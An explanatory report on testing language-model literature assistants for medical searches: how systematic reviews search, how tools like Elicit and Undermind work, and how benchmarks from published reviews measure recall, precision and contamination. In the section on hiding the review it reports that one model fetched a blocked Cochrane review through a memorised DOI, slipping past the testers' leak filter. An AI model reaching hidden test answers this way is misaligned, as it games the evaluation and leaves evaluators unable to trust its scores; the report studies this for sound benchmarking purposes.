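# Reliability of Language-Model Assistants for Medical Literature Searches

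## How systematic reviews search and what literature assistants do

A literature assistant is a tool that uses a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write text of its own, to find, select or summarise papers in reply to a question in ordinary language. Examples include Elicit, Consensus, Undermind and OpenEvidence, as well as general chatbots such as ChatGPT when someone asks them for studies. Researchers, students and doctors now use these tools on the medical literature, and testers usually measure how well they work by comparing them with a systematic review. Researchers conducting a systematic review try to find every study on a precise question by a documented method, and they choose which studies to include by rules fixed in advance. Testers treat the included studies as the right answer and count how many of them an assistant also found.

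Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026), in *Domain-specific Information Retrieval*, cite estimates that a systematic review takes 67 weeks on average to complete and publish, and that 23% of published reviews need updating within two years. Literature assistants are appealing because they reply in seconds or minutes. The easiest way to see which work an assistant skips is to compare how a systematic review and an assistant handle the same question.

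### One question through a systematic review

To review whether vitamin C helps against the common cold, reviewers first restate the question in terms of population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). In this case, they are people with a cold, vitamin C, placebo, and the number of days until symptoms go. Reviewers also set rules about study design, such as including only randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance. They write all of this into a protocol before anyone looks at results.

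Next, someone on the team, ideally a medical librarian, turns the question into a Boolean query, a database search built from terms joined by AND, OR and NOT. A simplified one might look like this:

```
(subject heading "Common Cold" OR "common cold" OR coryza OR "upper respiratory infection")
AND (subject heading "Ascorbic Acid" OR "vitamin C" OR ascorb*)
AND (randomized OR placebo OR randomly OR trial)
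```

Within each line, OR gathers different ways of expressing one concept. AND then keeps only the records that have at least one term from every line. Two sorts of term appear. The subject headings come from MeSH, the controlled vocabulary with which the US National Library of Medicine labels papers in MEDLINE, its index of medical journals. A heading catches a paper whatever words its authors chose. The other terms are free text, words that must occur in the title or abstract, and the asterisk stands for any ending, so that "ascorb*" finds both ascorbic and ascorbate. Searchers need both sorts because the headings do not reach every record. In February 2024, according to Cochrane's *Technical Supplement to Chapter 4* (2024), one widely used version of MEDLINE held about 37 million records, of which more than five million were still in process or outside the indexed part. (Cochrane is an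 international network that produces systematic reviews of health care, and its handbook is the standard manual for the craft.)

The third line is a filter for randomised trials. Cochrane publishes longer ones ready for use, which also remove records about animals only.

The query deliberately has no line for the outcome, the length of the cold. Arber, Wood and Miller explain in *Search strategy development* that titles, abstracts and headings often describe outcomes poorly or omit them, so a line of outcome terms would exclude relevant trials. It may also exclude them unevenly. They cite an analysis of Cochrane reviews in which about 10% had included outcomes in the search, and those outcomes were more likely than others to show a statistically significant benefit of the treatment. Every concept added with AND also risks excluding relevant trials. The query above will miss a trial if neither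 its abstract nor its headings mention vitamin C, perhaps because they refer only to "antioxidants". Cochrane therefore advises starting with as few concepts as possible and adding another only if the number of records becomes unmanageable.

Searchers test a draft query on relevant papers they already know. In an example from the EQUATOR Network, which collects guidelines for reporting health research, a team took candidate terms from five known relevant studies, then confirmed that the finished query retrieved those five and three more from earlier reviews.

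No database holds everything, so the team translates the query for others. Embase, a commercial index, covered about 12,000 current journals in June 2024, some 3,000 of them absent from MEDLINE. The choice of databases also depends on the topic. Cochrane's supplement reports that, for one review of social interventions, databases such as MEDLINE produced only four of 69 relevant studies, while a transport database produced about half. The team also searches the registers where researchers list trials, since a vitamin C trial that found no effect may never have been published and may be recorded only there.

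Reviewers then search citations, working backwards through the reference lists of the studies found so far and forwards to later papers that cite them. Neither method depends on guessing the right search terms, so both can find trials that the query missed. Cochrane nonetheless treats forwards searching only as an addition to other methods, because researchers may prefer to cite studies with positive results.

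The same trial report can appear in the search results three or four times, once from each source. Software and people remove the duplicates before screening begins. Two reviewers independently read each title and abstract and discard reports that clearly fail the eligibility criteria, then obtain the full text of the rest and judge again. The second reviewer is there to catch reports the first rejects by mistake. The reviewers extract data from the studies that pass both rounds, called the included studies, and calculate a combined result where the trials are similar enough.

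### What the search standards demand, and why

Klerings's *Large Language Models in der systematischen Literaturrecherche* is a German-language overview of the evidence up to August 2025. Klerings writes that a systematic search must be complete, transparent and reproducible so that the choice of literature does not bias the result.

Completeness matters because the studies a search misses are rarely a random sample. Trials with striking results are easier to publish and find. Cochrane's *Searching for studies* sets out fifteen standards, nine of them mandatory. It justifies most of its rules on where to look on the grounds that an extensive search reduces publication bias, the distortion that arises when a study's results affect whether it is published. The mandatory sources include CENTRAL (Cochrane's own register of controlled trials), MEDLINE, Embase if the reviewers have access to it,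 trial registers and the reference lists of included studies. Searching other databases, conference abstracts and theses is highly desirable, as is writing to experts.

Cochrane also warns against NOT. A searcher who wants studies of women and adds "NOT male" loses every trial that enrolled both sexes.

A mistake in a long query can go unnoticed and cause the search to miss studies, so many teams ask a second librarian to check the query. This procedure is called PRESS, for Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies. McGowan, Sampson and colleagues (2016), in *PRESS Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies*, list six things to examine: how well the query translates the research question, the operators, the subject headings, the free-text words, the spelling and line numbers, and any limits or filters. *PRESS 2015 Evidence-Based Checklist*, from CADTH, the Canadian agency that assesses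 health technologies, turns these into questions, such as whether the query uses too many or too few PICO elements. The librarians whom McGowan and colleagues surveyed thought the check was best done after the MEDLINE query is ready and before anyone translates it, which stops errors from spreading to the other databases. The studies McGowan and colleagues reviewed suggest that a structured check finds errors, and that the better headings and words it proposes retrieve additional studies.

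Transparent reporting lets readers judge whether a search was good enough. The reporting standard, *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021), is a sixteen-item checklist that calls for the name of every database and the platform used to search it, the date of the last search, and each query exactly as it was run. These details matter because MEDLINE is available on at least ten platforms, which interpret the same instruction differently. According to Cochrane's supplement, "diabetes ADJ2 screening" in Ovid allows one word between the two terms, while the corresponding "N2" in EBSCOhost allows two.

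A search is reproducible if someone else can run it again and get the same records, apart from new ones. Boolean queries are reproducible because a record either matches or does not. Reviewers rely on this themselves, since Cochrane requires them to rerun or update their searches within the twelve months before publication, and a team that updates the review years later starts from the old query. But Rethlefsen and colleagues cite a study in which only 64% of reviews with a librarian among the authors had reproducible searches, and the rate is probably lower without one.

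### The same question through a literature assistant

A user asks, "Does vitamin C shorten a cold?" Products handle the question differently, but a full assistant does roughly the following.

The assistant first converts the user's question into a form it can search with. A language model can write keyword queries, or the assistant can compute a vector from the question, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and compare it with vectors stored for the papers in the collection. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a paper on "ascorbic acid and the duration of upper respiratory symptoms" can rank high although it shares no important word with the question. This second method, called semantic search, saves the user from having to list synonyms. One drawback is that the comparison uses the whole question, including the outcome, which a librarian would have left out. Trials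 that measured the length of colds but reported something else in the abstract therefore tend to rank lower.

Literature assistants often search a single large index. Elicit in 2023 and Undermind in 2025 both drew on Semantic Scholar, a free index that covers all fields and now has about 225 million entries, far more than MEDLINE. The benefit of this size is limited because, as Kung (2023) noted in *Elicit*, Semantic Scholar did not reach articles behind paywalls, so for many trials the system can use only the abstract. An index made only of papers also omits unpublished trials.

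A Boolean query returns only the papers that match it, whereas a semantic search scores every paper by its similarity to the question, so the designers or the user must decide where to cut the list. Elicit returned eight papers when Kung reviewed it in April 2023. According to Giustini's *Undermind.ai* (2025), the free version of Undermind analysed 50 papers per search that year and the paid version more than 150. Klerings counts a fixed number of results, set without regard to the question, among the ways a tool can bias its output. A limit of 50 leaves ample room for all the trials on a question with six, but not on a question with 200.

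A language model then classifies each paper above the cut as relevant or not, which corresponds to screening. Finally, it writes an answer from the relevant papers, with citations. This process, in which a model writes from documents that a search has just supplied, is called retrieval-augmented generation.

Giustini, a medical librarian in Vancouver, asked Undermind the vitamin C question. The system first narrows the question in a conversation with the user. It then searches repeatedly, adjusts each search to what the last one found, follows citations, and uses a model (GPT-4 at the time) to sort the papers. After eight to ten minutes it emails a report that gives each paper a match score out of 100. The report also estimates what share of the relevant papers the search found, for example 93% after analysing 144 papers. Undermind bases this estimate on a curve, since new relevant papers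 turn up less often as they run out. The estimate covers only papers in Undermind's own index that its model considers relevant, so it cannot replace the recall that testers measure against a review. An Undermind employee told Giustini that Google Scholar might be better for simple questions like vitamin C and colds, and that Undermind was meant for complex research topics.

Giustini mainly criticized Undermind for giving users no search strategy that anyone could report or repeat. He added that most similar platforms have the same defect.

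Four kinds of assistant come up in the tests, and results for one say little about another.

- **Chatbots without search** write from what the model absorbed in training. They consult no index while answering, and they can produce a reference to a paper that does not exist.
- **Chatbots with web search** send queries to a general search engine and write from the pages that come back, which may be journal articles, news reports or a vitamin seller's website. Their deep-research modes are agents that search in many rounds, read sources and write a long cited report.
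- **Scholarly platforms** such as Elicit, Consensus, Scite and Undermind search an index of academic papers. Scite's speciality is showing whether later papers support or dispute a finding.
- **Answer engines for clinicians**, of which OpenEvidence is the best known, work from medical sources and aim at a short cited answer that a doctor can use during the working day.

The boundaries between types of search tool change over time. Kung found in 2023 that Elicit had no Boolean syntax or subject headings. Elicit now advertises reproducible keyword searches alongside semantic ones, removal of duplicates, and screening of up to 40,000 papers. A 2023 test of Elicit and a test of its current systematic-review product are therefore tests of different tools.

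The model's job also matters. Klerings distinguishes between using a model to write a Boolean query, which a person then runs in PubMed (the free website for searching MEDLINE), and using a tool to fetch the papers itself. In the first case, the search is as transparent and repeatable as any other, even if the query is bad. In the second, any variation in the model's behaviour directly affects the list of papers, and Klerings found reports that Elicit gave different results for the same prompt.

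### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a search performed. Recall, which medical authors often call sensitivity, is the share of all relevant papers that the search found. Precision is the share of the papers it returned that were relevant.

Suppose a review of vitamin C and colds includes 20 studies (the numbers here are invented). Its Boolean query returned 900 records, including 18 of the 20 studies. The query's recall is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and its precision is 18 out of 900, or 2%. An assistant given the same question returns ten papers, eight of which are among the 20. Its precision is 80%, forty times higher, but its recall is 40%.

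| | Papers returned | Included studies among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean query | 900 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 2% |
| Literature assistant | 10 | 8 of 20 | 40% | 80% |

The figures for the Boolean query are realistic. Klerings gives a median recall of 88% (range 65% to 100%) and a usual precision of 2% for queries that people write. Arber and colleagues cite a study of 94 health reviews that found a typical precision of about 3%. Even experts' queries commonly miss about an eighth of the studies, which is one reason reviewers also search registers and reference lists.

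At a precision of 2%, reviewers read 50 records for every relevant study. They accept this because an irrelevant record takes only half a minute to screen, whereas a trial missing from the search results will usually never be found. At half a minute each, 900 titles and abstracts take one person seven and a half hours, or fifteen hours in total if two people each screen them all, which is little in a 67-week project. The Cochrane Handbook makes the same argument in a passage that the University of Newcastle's *Develop a search strategy* quotes for its students. Verberne and colleagues point out that missing a trial can lead to a wrong conclusion about a treatment, and so to worse care.

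A doctor with five minutes before the next patient, by contrast, will not read 900 abstracts or wait ten minutes for a report. Giustini judged Undermind unsuitable for quick answers at the point of care for this reason. Medical professionals were already searching quickly before language models. In a 2013 survey of 430 of them, described by Verberne and colleagues, trainees, general practitioners and specialists all named general search engines as their most used source of medical information. For a doctor in a hurry, three good papers at the top of the list are more useful than eighteen scattered through hundreds, and a misleading paper among the top three does real harm.

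A search with high precision can still miss relevant papers without the doctor knowing. All eight papers in the invented example are relevant, but a system that follows citations, or ranks much-cited papers first, will probably favour the trials that other researchers cite most. If those trials lean towards positive results, the doctor reads eight sound trials and thinks better of vitamin C than all twenty would justify.

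## Turning published reviews into test answers

A published systematic review supplies the question, the inclusion rules and the list of included studies, which are most of what a tester needs to test a literature assistant. That list, or the part of it the tester can use, becomes the reference set, the papers treated as correct answers.

To turn a published review into a test item, the tester takes the review's question and selection rules, copies its list of papers, matches each paper to a database record, adds plausible wrong papers, sets a date after which papers no longer count, and hides the review from the system. Each step can introduce errors that later look like the assistant's. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes its procedure in enough detail to follow from start to finish. Its benchmark, a fixed set of test items for comparing systems, consists of 422 reviews from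 the Nature Portfolio, a family of journals that includes *Nature*.

### Choosing reviews and restating their questions

Xie and colleagues started from more than 60,000 search hits for "meta-analysis" or "systematic review". (A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies.) Removing duplicates and articles outside their scope left 34,375 candidates. About 50 annotators, mostly senior undergraduates and graduate students, checked these by hand and kept open-access articles whose complete list of included studies was available in the text, supplements or linked data. The team then dropped unreliable records and reviews with more than 300 entries, which left 422 reviews, just over 1% of the candidates.

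These 422 reviews probably differ from reviews in general. Reviews with a complete, legible list are likely to be better reported than average. The cap of 300 also removed the questions with the most evidence, where an assistant that stops after 50 papers would do worst.

Reviews often scatter their rules over several sections, so testers have to restate them. Xie and colleagues put each question into PICO fields, replacing the intervention with an exposure, such as salt intake, for observational studies. A language model drafted most of the fields and annotators corrected them. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, had a model rewrite the stated objectives of some 9,000 Cochrane reviews as questions. Two medical students checked 100 of these and found 92% faithful to the review. An assistant could answer an unfaithful question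 well and still disagree with the answer key.

A short question such as "Does vitamin C shorten a cold?" also leaves open whether to count trials in children, trials that gave vitamin C together with zinc, or trials in which people started the tablets before they fell ill. Reviewers settle these points in their eligibility criteria. An assistant that receives only the question has to guess, and the test counts a reasonable guess as an error if the reviewers decided otherwise. Xie and colleagues gave every system the PICO fields and most systems the full eligibility criteria, although withholding the criteria from two of the systems changed recall by less than six points.

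### Copying the list: studies and articles

The annotators copied 15,921 entries from the 422 lists. An entry can refer to a study or an article. A study is an investigation, such as one randomised trial with its own group of patients. An article is a publication about a study, and one study can lead to several, such as a main report, a five-year follow-up, a paper on side effects and a conference abstract. Reviewers doing a meta-analysis must not count the same patients twice, so they group all the articles on a trial and treat them as one study. Databases such as PubMed hold a separate record for each article.

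The difference between trials and articles affects scores. Suppose the vitamin C review cites a trial's main report and the assistant returns the follow-up paper. A doctor would say the assistant found the trial, but a test that compares article identifiers would record one missed paper and one wrong paper. If the review instead lists all four articles on the trial, an assistant that finds those four scores as well as one that finds four different trials.

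One review in MetaSyn is about whether continuing antidepressants after recovery prevents relapse. It reports 40 trials, and its reference set contains 33 articles. These numbers count different things, so the difference does not mean that seven trials are missing. *Validation of the global resource of eczema trials (GREAT database)* describes the same problem in a check of a database of eczema trials against published reviews. Seven of 88 trials seemed to be missing from the database, but two of the seven were extra articles about a trial it already contained.

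The right list of papers also depends on how much of the review the question covers. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) uses Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests, each of which covers several outcomes, such as how accurate a test is in one age group. One outcome typically has fewer relevant papers than the whole review. A tester who asks about one outcome but scores the answer against the review's full list will penalize the assistant for leaving out irrelevant papers.

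### Matching entries to database records

Automatic scoring requires an identifier for each paper, but a printed list gives only titles or citations. Xie and colleagues searched PubMed for every title and linked those that matched. On average, they matched 51.6% of a review's titles. In the 86 reviews they set aside for testing, the average was 67.7%, probably partly because they deliberately oversampled reviews with many included articles. The 422 reviews report an average of 38.4 included studies or articles, of which 17.5 were linked to PubMed.

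Many of the unmatched papers are probably not in PubMed, because clinical reviews, especially in oncology, often draw on Embase, trial registers and conference proceedings. Others may be in PubMed under a slightly different title.

Studies that the tester can't match are left out of the scoring. Suppose a review includes 40 studies and the tester can match 20 of them (again, invented numbers). An assistant that finds 18 of those 20 gets a recall of 90%, but if it found none of the others, it found only 45% of the evidence. The omitted studies are also likely to be the hard ones to find, such as conference abstracts and trials that appear only in a register, so the remaining studies are easier to find than the full set. Xie and colleagues state that their reference sets cover only the part of each list with PubMed links, and they publish the unmatched titles so that others can look for them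 elsewhere.

Even a register built for trials has gaps of this kind. *Using the Cochrane Central Register of Controlled Trials* examined 50 Cochrane reviews that together listed 247 trial-registration records. Running the reviews' own search strategies in CENTRAL recovered 200 of those records.

Testers can match references to papers on more than the title. Achkar, Gollub and Potthast (2026), in *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science*, first looked for a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give an article. If a reference had none, they required a close match of title and author and checked the year. Strict matching loses some correct papers, but loose matching can link a reference to the wrong paper, and assistants then get credit for returning it.

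### Adding plausible wrong papers

A test also needs papers that an assistant should reject. Xie and colleagues kept the other results that PubMed returned when they searched for the titles, and added a smaller random sample. All 422 reviews share the resulting collection of 140,585 records. For an average test review, about 20 of these count as correct and the rest as wrong.

Many of the wrong papers look right because they came up in a search for the title of an included study. One review required trials that compared time-restricted eating plus exercise with a group that did the same exercise. The near misses included trials with other eating schedules or exercise programmes, and protocols, which describe a planned trial and have no results. Xie and colleagues looked at the 1,135 wrong papers that their best search method ranked in its first 20 results for the test reviews. About 15% were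 other reviews, and 3% were protocols or similar publications. For the remaining 82%, the title was not enough to decide, and someone would have to compare the abstract or full text with the review's rules.

A paper counts as wrong here if it is not on the review's matched list, even if the reviewers never saw it. In older collections, the wrong papers come from the records the reviewers' own search retrieved, so someone had considered and rejected each one.

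The collection's small size also makes the task easier. It holds less than 0.5% as many records as MEDLINE, and the developers made sure it included every correct paper. The same search method would probably have lower recall on all of PubMed.

### Setting the search date

A review covers the literature up to its last search. Reviews typically take more than a year to complete and publish, so one that appears in late 2026 may rest on a search from 2025. An assistant used today will rightly return newer trials, but the test counts them as errors, and in a ranked list they also push down the papers the review included.

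Xie and colleagues measured how much papers published after a review's last search affect test scores. They used recall at 20, the share of the reference set that appears among the first 20 results, and their best method reached 53.5%. They then removed every paper published after the year of the review's last search and moved the next papers up to fill the gaps. This raised the same method's recall at 20 to 66.4% and its precision among the first 20 results from 34.0% to 43.9%. Of the 1,135 apparent errors, 627 were papers from later years.

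They nonetheless left the filter out of their main results because the dates were not reliable or precise enough. Some reviews give no clear end date for their search or report an updated search. An article can also appear online one year, in print the next, and in the database later still. Reviewers had included twelve papers dated after the year their search ended, so the filter would have deleted correct answers. The filter also works only by year, so if a review's search ended in March 2020, papers from November 2020 stay in.

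More precise dates would help only if the databases recorded them correctly. *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests agents on recent biomedical studies, found that a database may give 1 January when the month and day are missing, so a paper from November can pass a cutoff set in June of the same year. The benchmark applies the cutoff in every query, rechecks the date of each returned record, and removes links to later papers that cite it.

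### Hiding the review

A review's reference list contains the answers, so the tester must keep the review away from the assistant. This is easy in a closed collection. Xie and colleagues delete the review from the search results and leave its title out of the instructions. On the open web, an agent can find the review, a summary of it or a news story about it. Researchers call it contamination when a test answer reaches the system through a live search or its training data.

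In *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) compared how well agents answer questions drawn from published reviews when they can and cannot find the review itself. He took 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026, and in late October he ran four openly available models as agents that could search PubMed and Europe PMC, a similar European database. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it gave the review's conclusion, effect size, certainty of evidence and harms. With no restrictions, the agents found the review in 83% to 87% of runs and averaged between 0.839 and 0.895. They retrieved only 4% to 6% of the papers in its reference list, so they were mostly reporting a synthesis that somebody else had done. When Gumus hid all Cochrane reviews and limited the search to papers from before the review's search date, average scores fell to between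 0.320 and 0.570.

Contamination does not explain the whole drop in scores. Each agent could exchange at most 40 messages with its tools, and without the review 43 of 160 runs reached no answer. When Gumus doubled the limit for three of the agents on the 24 questions where any agent had run out, two of those agents gained almost 0.3 points. Both still did much worse than they had with the review available.

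Whether finding the review counts as cheating depends on what the tester wants to know. A doctor would want an assistant to find a recent Cochrane review and report it accurately. In the unrestricted runs, 2.3% of answers failed when the agent had read the review, compared with 29.8% when it had never retrieved it. But to test whether an assistant can find and combine the original trials, the tester has to hide the review.

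Jung and colleagues tested larger commercial systems in the same two ways. They split each answer and each Cochrane conclusion into single facts. Their score, from 0 to 1, combined the share of the assistant's facts that the review supported with the share of the review's facts that the assistant covered. Their filter blocked Cochrane's websites, any title containing "cochrane" or matching the review's title, and anything published after the review. It lowered every system's score, by 0.020 to 0.172. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, fell from 0.508 to 0.337. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, later reached 0.411 with the filter on.

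In a check of 150 tool results, the filter caught 97% of the leaks on average, and those it missed were indirect, such as news coverage. Earlier versions of a review can also get past it if they had a different title. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used its browsing tool to request a review from Europe PMC with a DOI it had memorised in training, and Jung and colleagues had to block that route manually. The filter also blocks any page that contains the word "cochrane", including some legitimate sources, so part of the drop may come from losing evidence that the systems were entitled to use.

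Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied medical exam questions, many of which are copied across the web. They distinguish pages that only name the benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain the question with its answer. In one set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, an agent could find the answers to almost a quarter of the questions online. Its accuracy on that set rose from 19% just before it opened a page with the answer to 79% one step later. They estimate that contamination inflated overall scores by up to 4%.

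That is far less than the drop Jung and colleagues found, probably because the models could already answer most exam questions without searching. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 US licensing exam questions, but it answered 99% correctly with web search and 97% without, so the leaked answers could add little to its score. A review's list of 40 trials is much harder to memorize.

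Limiting an assistant to scholarly sources does not always keep it from finding test answers. Valyu, an agent that seems to search mainly curated sources such as PubMed, found no leaked answers to the licensing questions. But when Wang and colleagues gave it questions that other researchers had written from PubMed abstracts, it found the source for 78% of them. Answers taken from published reviews are also in the scholarly literature, so such an assistant could find them too.

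### Answers from training data

A model trained on a review may be able to name the review's studies without searching. Companies seldom disclose their training data, so testers cannot check this directly. Instead, they usually test with reviews published after the model's training ended. Jung and colleagues used 268 Cochrane reviews published after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models they tested.

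This protects the review but not the trials in it, which are older and may be well known. Many reviews are also updates of earlier ones. Gumus recorded whether the review behind each question had an earlier version. On the 18 questions where that version had reached the same conclusion, every agent scored 0.03 to 0.15 higher than on questions with no earlier version. The agents may have remembered the old version or found it in a search.

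The results of Jung and colleagues suggest that memory contributes a lot to the scores. On reviews published after its training, GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 without search tools and 0.300 when it could search with the filter on. A model may legitimately know the major trials on a subject, so this need not be contamination. Still, a good answer does not prove that the assistant searched well.

This protection also wears off, because the next generation of models will have trained on newer reviews. Jung and colleagues therefore add new Cochrane reviews every month. Their collection grew by about a dozen reviews a month, from 9,107 in January 2026 to 9,214 in October, so a tester who uses only very recent reviews will have few to work with.

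### Mistakes in the reviewers' own list

Even a perfect copy of the list would reproduce the reviewers' mistakes. In *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, a team updated its own earlier review and found two studies that the first version should have included. The first version missed one because a single author had selected the studies. The other turned up in the reference list of a study that the first version did not include. The eczema researchers found three trials that they thought belonged in a Cochrane review of treatments against staphylococcal bacteria. They based this on the trial reports and the review's published rules, but the reviewers may have had an unpublished reason for leaving the trials out.

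Inclusion rules leave room for judgement. If the vitamin C review covers "adults with a cold", it is unclear whether it should include a trial in marathon runners who took the vitamin before and during their colds. Two reviewers may disagree, discuss it and reach a decision that another pair might have made the other way, and the published list shows only the final decision.

Reviews on the same topic therefore list different studies, partly through oversight and partly because their inclusion rules differ. In *Comparison of a traditional systematic review approach with review-of-reviews and semi-automation*, a team tried to update a review by collecting the studies from 30 existing reviews instead of searching from scratch. They found 33 eligible studies and missed 26, a sensitivity of 56%. Many of the existing reviews excluded observational studies or studies without a comparison group,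 which the update allowed.

Such gaps lower the measured precision of an assistant that finds trials the reviewers missed. Suppose 22 trials meet the vitamin C review's rules and the reviewers found 20 of them. An assistant that returns all 22 gets 100% recall but only 91% precision, because the test counts the two extra trials as errors. An assistant that returns only the reviewers' 20 gets 100% on both. A difference of a few points between two assistants may therefore come from gaps in the answer key, and a tester can find out only by reading the papers counted as errors.

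### Ordinary bibliographies as answer keys

Many tests of literature search use a simpler answer key, the bibliography of any research paper. The tester hides the bibliography and asks the system to find the papers it lists. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) checked such keys using 250 computer-science papers from June 2025, with 9,204 citations between them. A language model rated only 51% of the cited papers as at least moderately relevant to the paper that cited them. For lists of the same length from the two best automatic ranking methods, the figures were 86% and 88%.

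Authors often have good reasons to cite a paper on another topic. They may be crediting the source of a standard algorithm, a piece of software or a founding idea, and the abstract of such a paper will not mention the citing authors' subject. Authors also cited their own or a co-author's work more often than the best ranking methods chose such papers (5.1% against roughly 2%). But the judge rated these citations slightly higher than the others, so self-citation does not explain the low ratings.

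The 51% does not show that half the citations were poor. The ranking methods compared the text of the citing paper with the titles and abstracts of candidates, and the judge worked from the same material, so it favored what the methods were built to find. Sahu and colleagues used a single judge and did not check its ratings against those of people. Model judges can differ widely on a question like this. When Gumus had two models decide whether answers cited an irrelevant source, one marked 43% of the answers and the other 1%. The 250 papers also provide little direct evidence about medicine.

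Full reference lists make poor answer keys for medical reviews too. They contain the included studies, but also statistical handbooks, background on the disease, earlier reviews and sometimes studies that the reviewers rejected. The list of included studies holds only papers that someone checked against the review's rules. In *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews*, Achkar, Gollub and colleagues (2026) collected 301,871 reviews with their reference lists, and they caution that these are not lists of included studies. They ran simplified versions of the reviewers' own Boolean queries for 12,005 of the reviews and recovered an average of 24.5% of the references, whereas Klerings gives a median recall of 88% for human queries. Much of the gap must come from the simplification, which removed subject headings, and from running every query in a single index, but even a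 well-written query for vitamin C trials would not find the statistics handbooks in a review's reference list.

### Experts rating pooled results

Testers can also build an answer key without a published review. They put the same question to several tools, merge the results, and remove duplicates. Experts then rate each paper without knowing which tool found it, and the papers they accept become the key. Testers have used this method with cardiology questions. It works for questions that nobody has reviewed, includes the newest trials, and lets testers credit an assistant for good papers that reviewers overlooked.

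The drawback is that the answer key depends on the tools being tested. A trial that none of them found never reaches the experts, so recall becomes each tool's share of the relevant trials that the tools found between them. If they all miss the same ten trials, no tool's score drops. The risk is greatest when tools search the same index, as Elicit and Undermind both did with Semantic Scholar. In the MetaSyn tests, twelve system configurations together failed to retrieve 132 of the 1,677 correct papers, so a pool built from their results would have left out all 132.

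A pooled key also puts tools tested later at a disadvantage. If a new tool returns a relevant trial that was not in the pool, the test counts it as wrong unless the testers bring the experts back to judge it. Among contributing tools, one that added 50 papers to the pool has more chances to get its results into the key than one that added ten.

Expert ratings are also slow, and experts disagree. Jung and colleagues had two doctors decide whether a Cochrane review supported, contradicted or did not address particular statements. The doctors took about six minutes per statement and agreed on 69% of them. Rating the relevance of papers is a different task, but it also requires judgement.

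### Older collections and what the new ones add

Testers used Cochrane's lists of included studies as answer keys before language models became common. In 2013, *Google Scholar as replacement for systematic literature searches* checked how many of the studies included in a set of Cochrane reviews Google Scholar could find. Computer scientists then built reusable collections, mainly to develop software that helps reviewers screen studies.

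| Collection | Year | Reviews | What counts as correct | Candidate papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEF TAR | 2017–2019 | 50, 30 and 49 in three yearly rounds | Reviewers' decisions | Records found for each review |
| SYNERGY | 2023 | 26 | Reviewers' decisions | 169,288 in separate pools |
| CSMeD | 2023 | 325 | Reviewers' decisions | Nine earlier collections combined |
| SR4CS | 2026 | 1,212, all in computer science | Full reference lists | 104,316 |
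| Webis-SR4ALL-26 | 2026 | 301,871 | Full reference lists | OpenAlex, an open index of all fields |
| MetaSyn | 2026 | 422 | Included studies with a PubMed link | 140,585 shared by all reviews |

CLEF TAR came out of a yearly European evaluation exercise, whose organisers took Cochrane reviews and supplied the expert queries, the records they retrieved and the relevance decisions. CSMeD includes all three rounds of CLEF TAR, so a system that does well on both collections has partly been tested on the same data. Researchers still use CLEF TAR, and *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* tested its methods on it in 2026. The collection's age does little harm when a method does not rely on a language model's memory, but it is a serious problem for testing a chatbot, because the reviews and their lists have been public for years and the model may have trained on them.

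These older collections mostly suit tests of screening, because each review comes with its own pool of candidates. In MetaSyn, a system must find the papers for one review among those for all the others, and a tester can trace each correct paper from the search results to the final report to see where the system lost it. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) covers the later stages, with 42,981 retrieved records for screening by title and abstract, 1,012 full texts, and data that people extracted from 888 included papers.

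The largest collections have less detail about each review. Achkar and colleagues found the reviews for Webis-SR4ALL-26 mainly by searching titles, and they could obtain the full text of about a quarter. Only 38,292 of the 301,871 records include an objective, a search strategy and eligibility criteria. They checked 20 records from which their software had extracted almost nothing, and most were corrections, supplementary files or registration documents that contained no review.

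## Calculating recall and precision

Even with a finished reference set, a tester has to decide which studies to count, how far down the results to look and how to combine scores from several reviews. These decisions can greatly change the recall and precision calculated for the same output.

In a hypothetical test, an assistant gets two questions from published reviews. The review of zinc for colds has 10 included studies, and the review of exercise for back pain has 100. The assistant returns 50 papers for each question. Its zinc list contains 9 of the 10 studies, and its back-pain list contains 40 of the 100. The plain calculation gives a recall of 90% and a precision of 18% for zinc, and a recall of 40% and a precision of 80% for back pain.

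### Which studies to count

Suppose the tester matches papers by DOI, and only 80 of the 100 back-pain studies have one, including all 40 that the assistant found. If the tester drops the other 20 from the denominator, recall rises from 40% to 50%. If the assistant's index holds only 60 of the 100 studies and the tester counts only those, recall is 67%. All ten zinc studies have DOIs, so dropping studies without one doesn't change recall. Nine are in the index and the assistant found all nine, so counting only indexed studies gives a recall of 100%.

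Recall calculated over all included studies shows how much of the evidence a user would get. Recall calculated over only the indexed studies shows how well the search works on papers it can reach, which helps a developer but not a reviewer who needs the other 40. Using only the studies with DOIs as the denominator is just a convenience.

The choice of denominator can change which tool has the higher recall. Bramer and colleagues (2013), in *The comparative recall of Google Scholar versus PubMed in identical searches*, looked for 541 studies that published reviews had included. The first 1,000 results in Google Scholar contained 389 of them (72%), and PubMed's results contained 369 (68%). But PubMed lacked 48 of the studies, and Google Scholar lacked ten. If recall counts only the studies each one held, PubMed leads by 75% to 73%. Two published tests of Elicit reach conflicting results, and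 readers should check the denominators before comparing them.

### Where to stop counting

Suppose the first ten zinc results include six of the ten relevant studies, and the first ten back-pain results include nine of the hundred. Recall at 10 is then 60% for zinc and 9% for back pain. The back-pain list is nearly perfect, but its recall is low because ten results can't contain more than 10% of 100 studies. If the assistant returned 200 papers instead of 50, it might find 55 of the back-pain studies. It would still find only nine for zinc, because the tenth is not in its index, so the extra 150 zinc papers would only give the user more to read.

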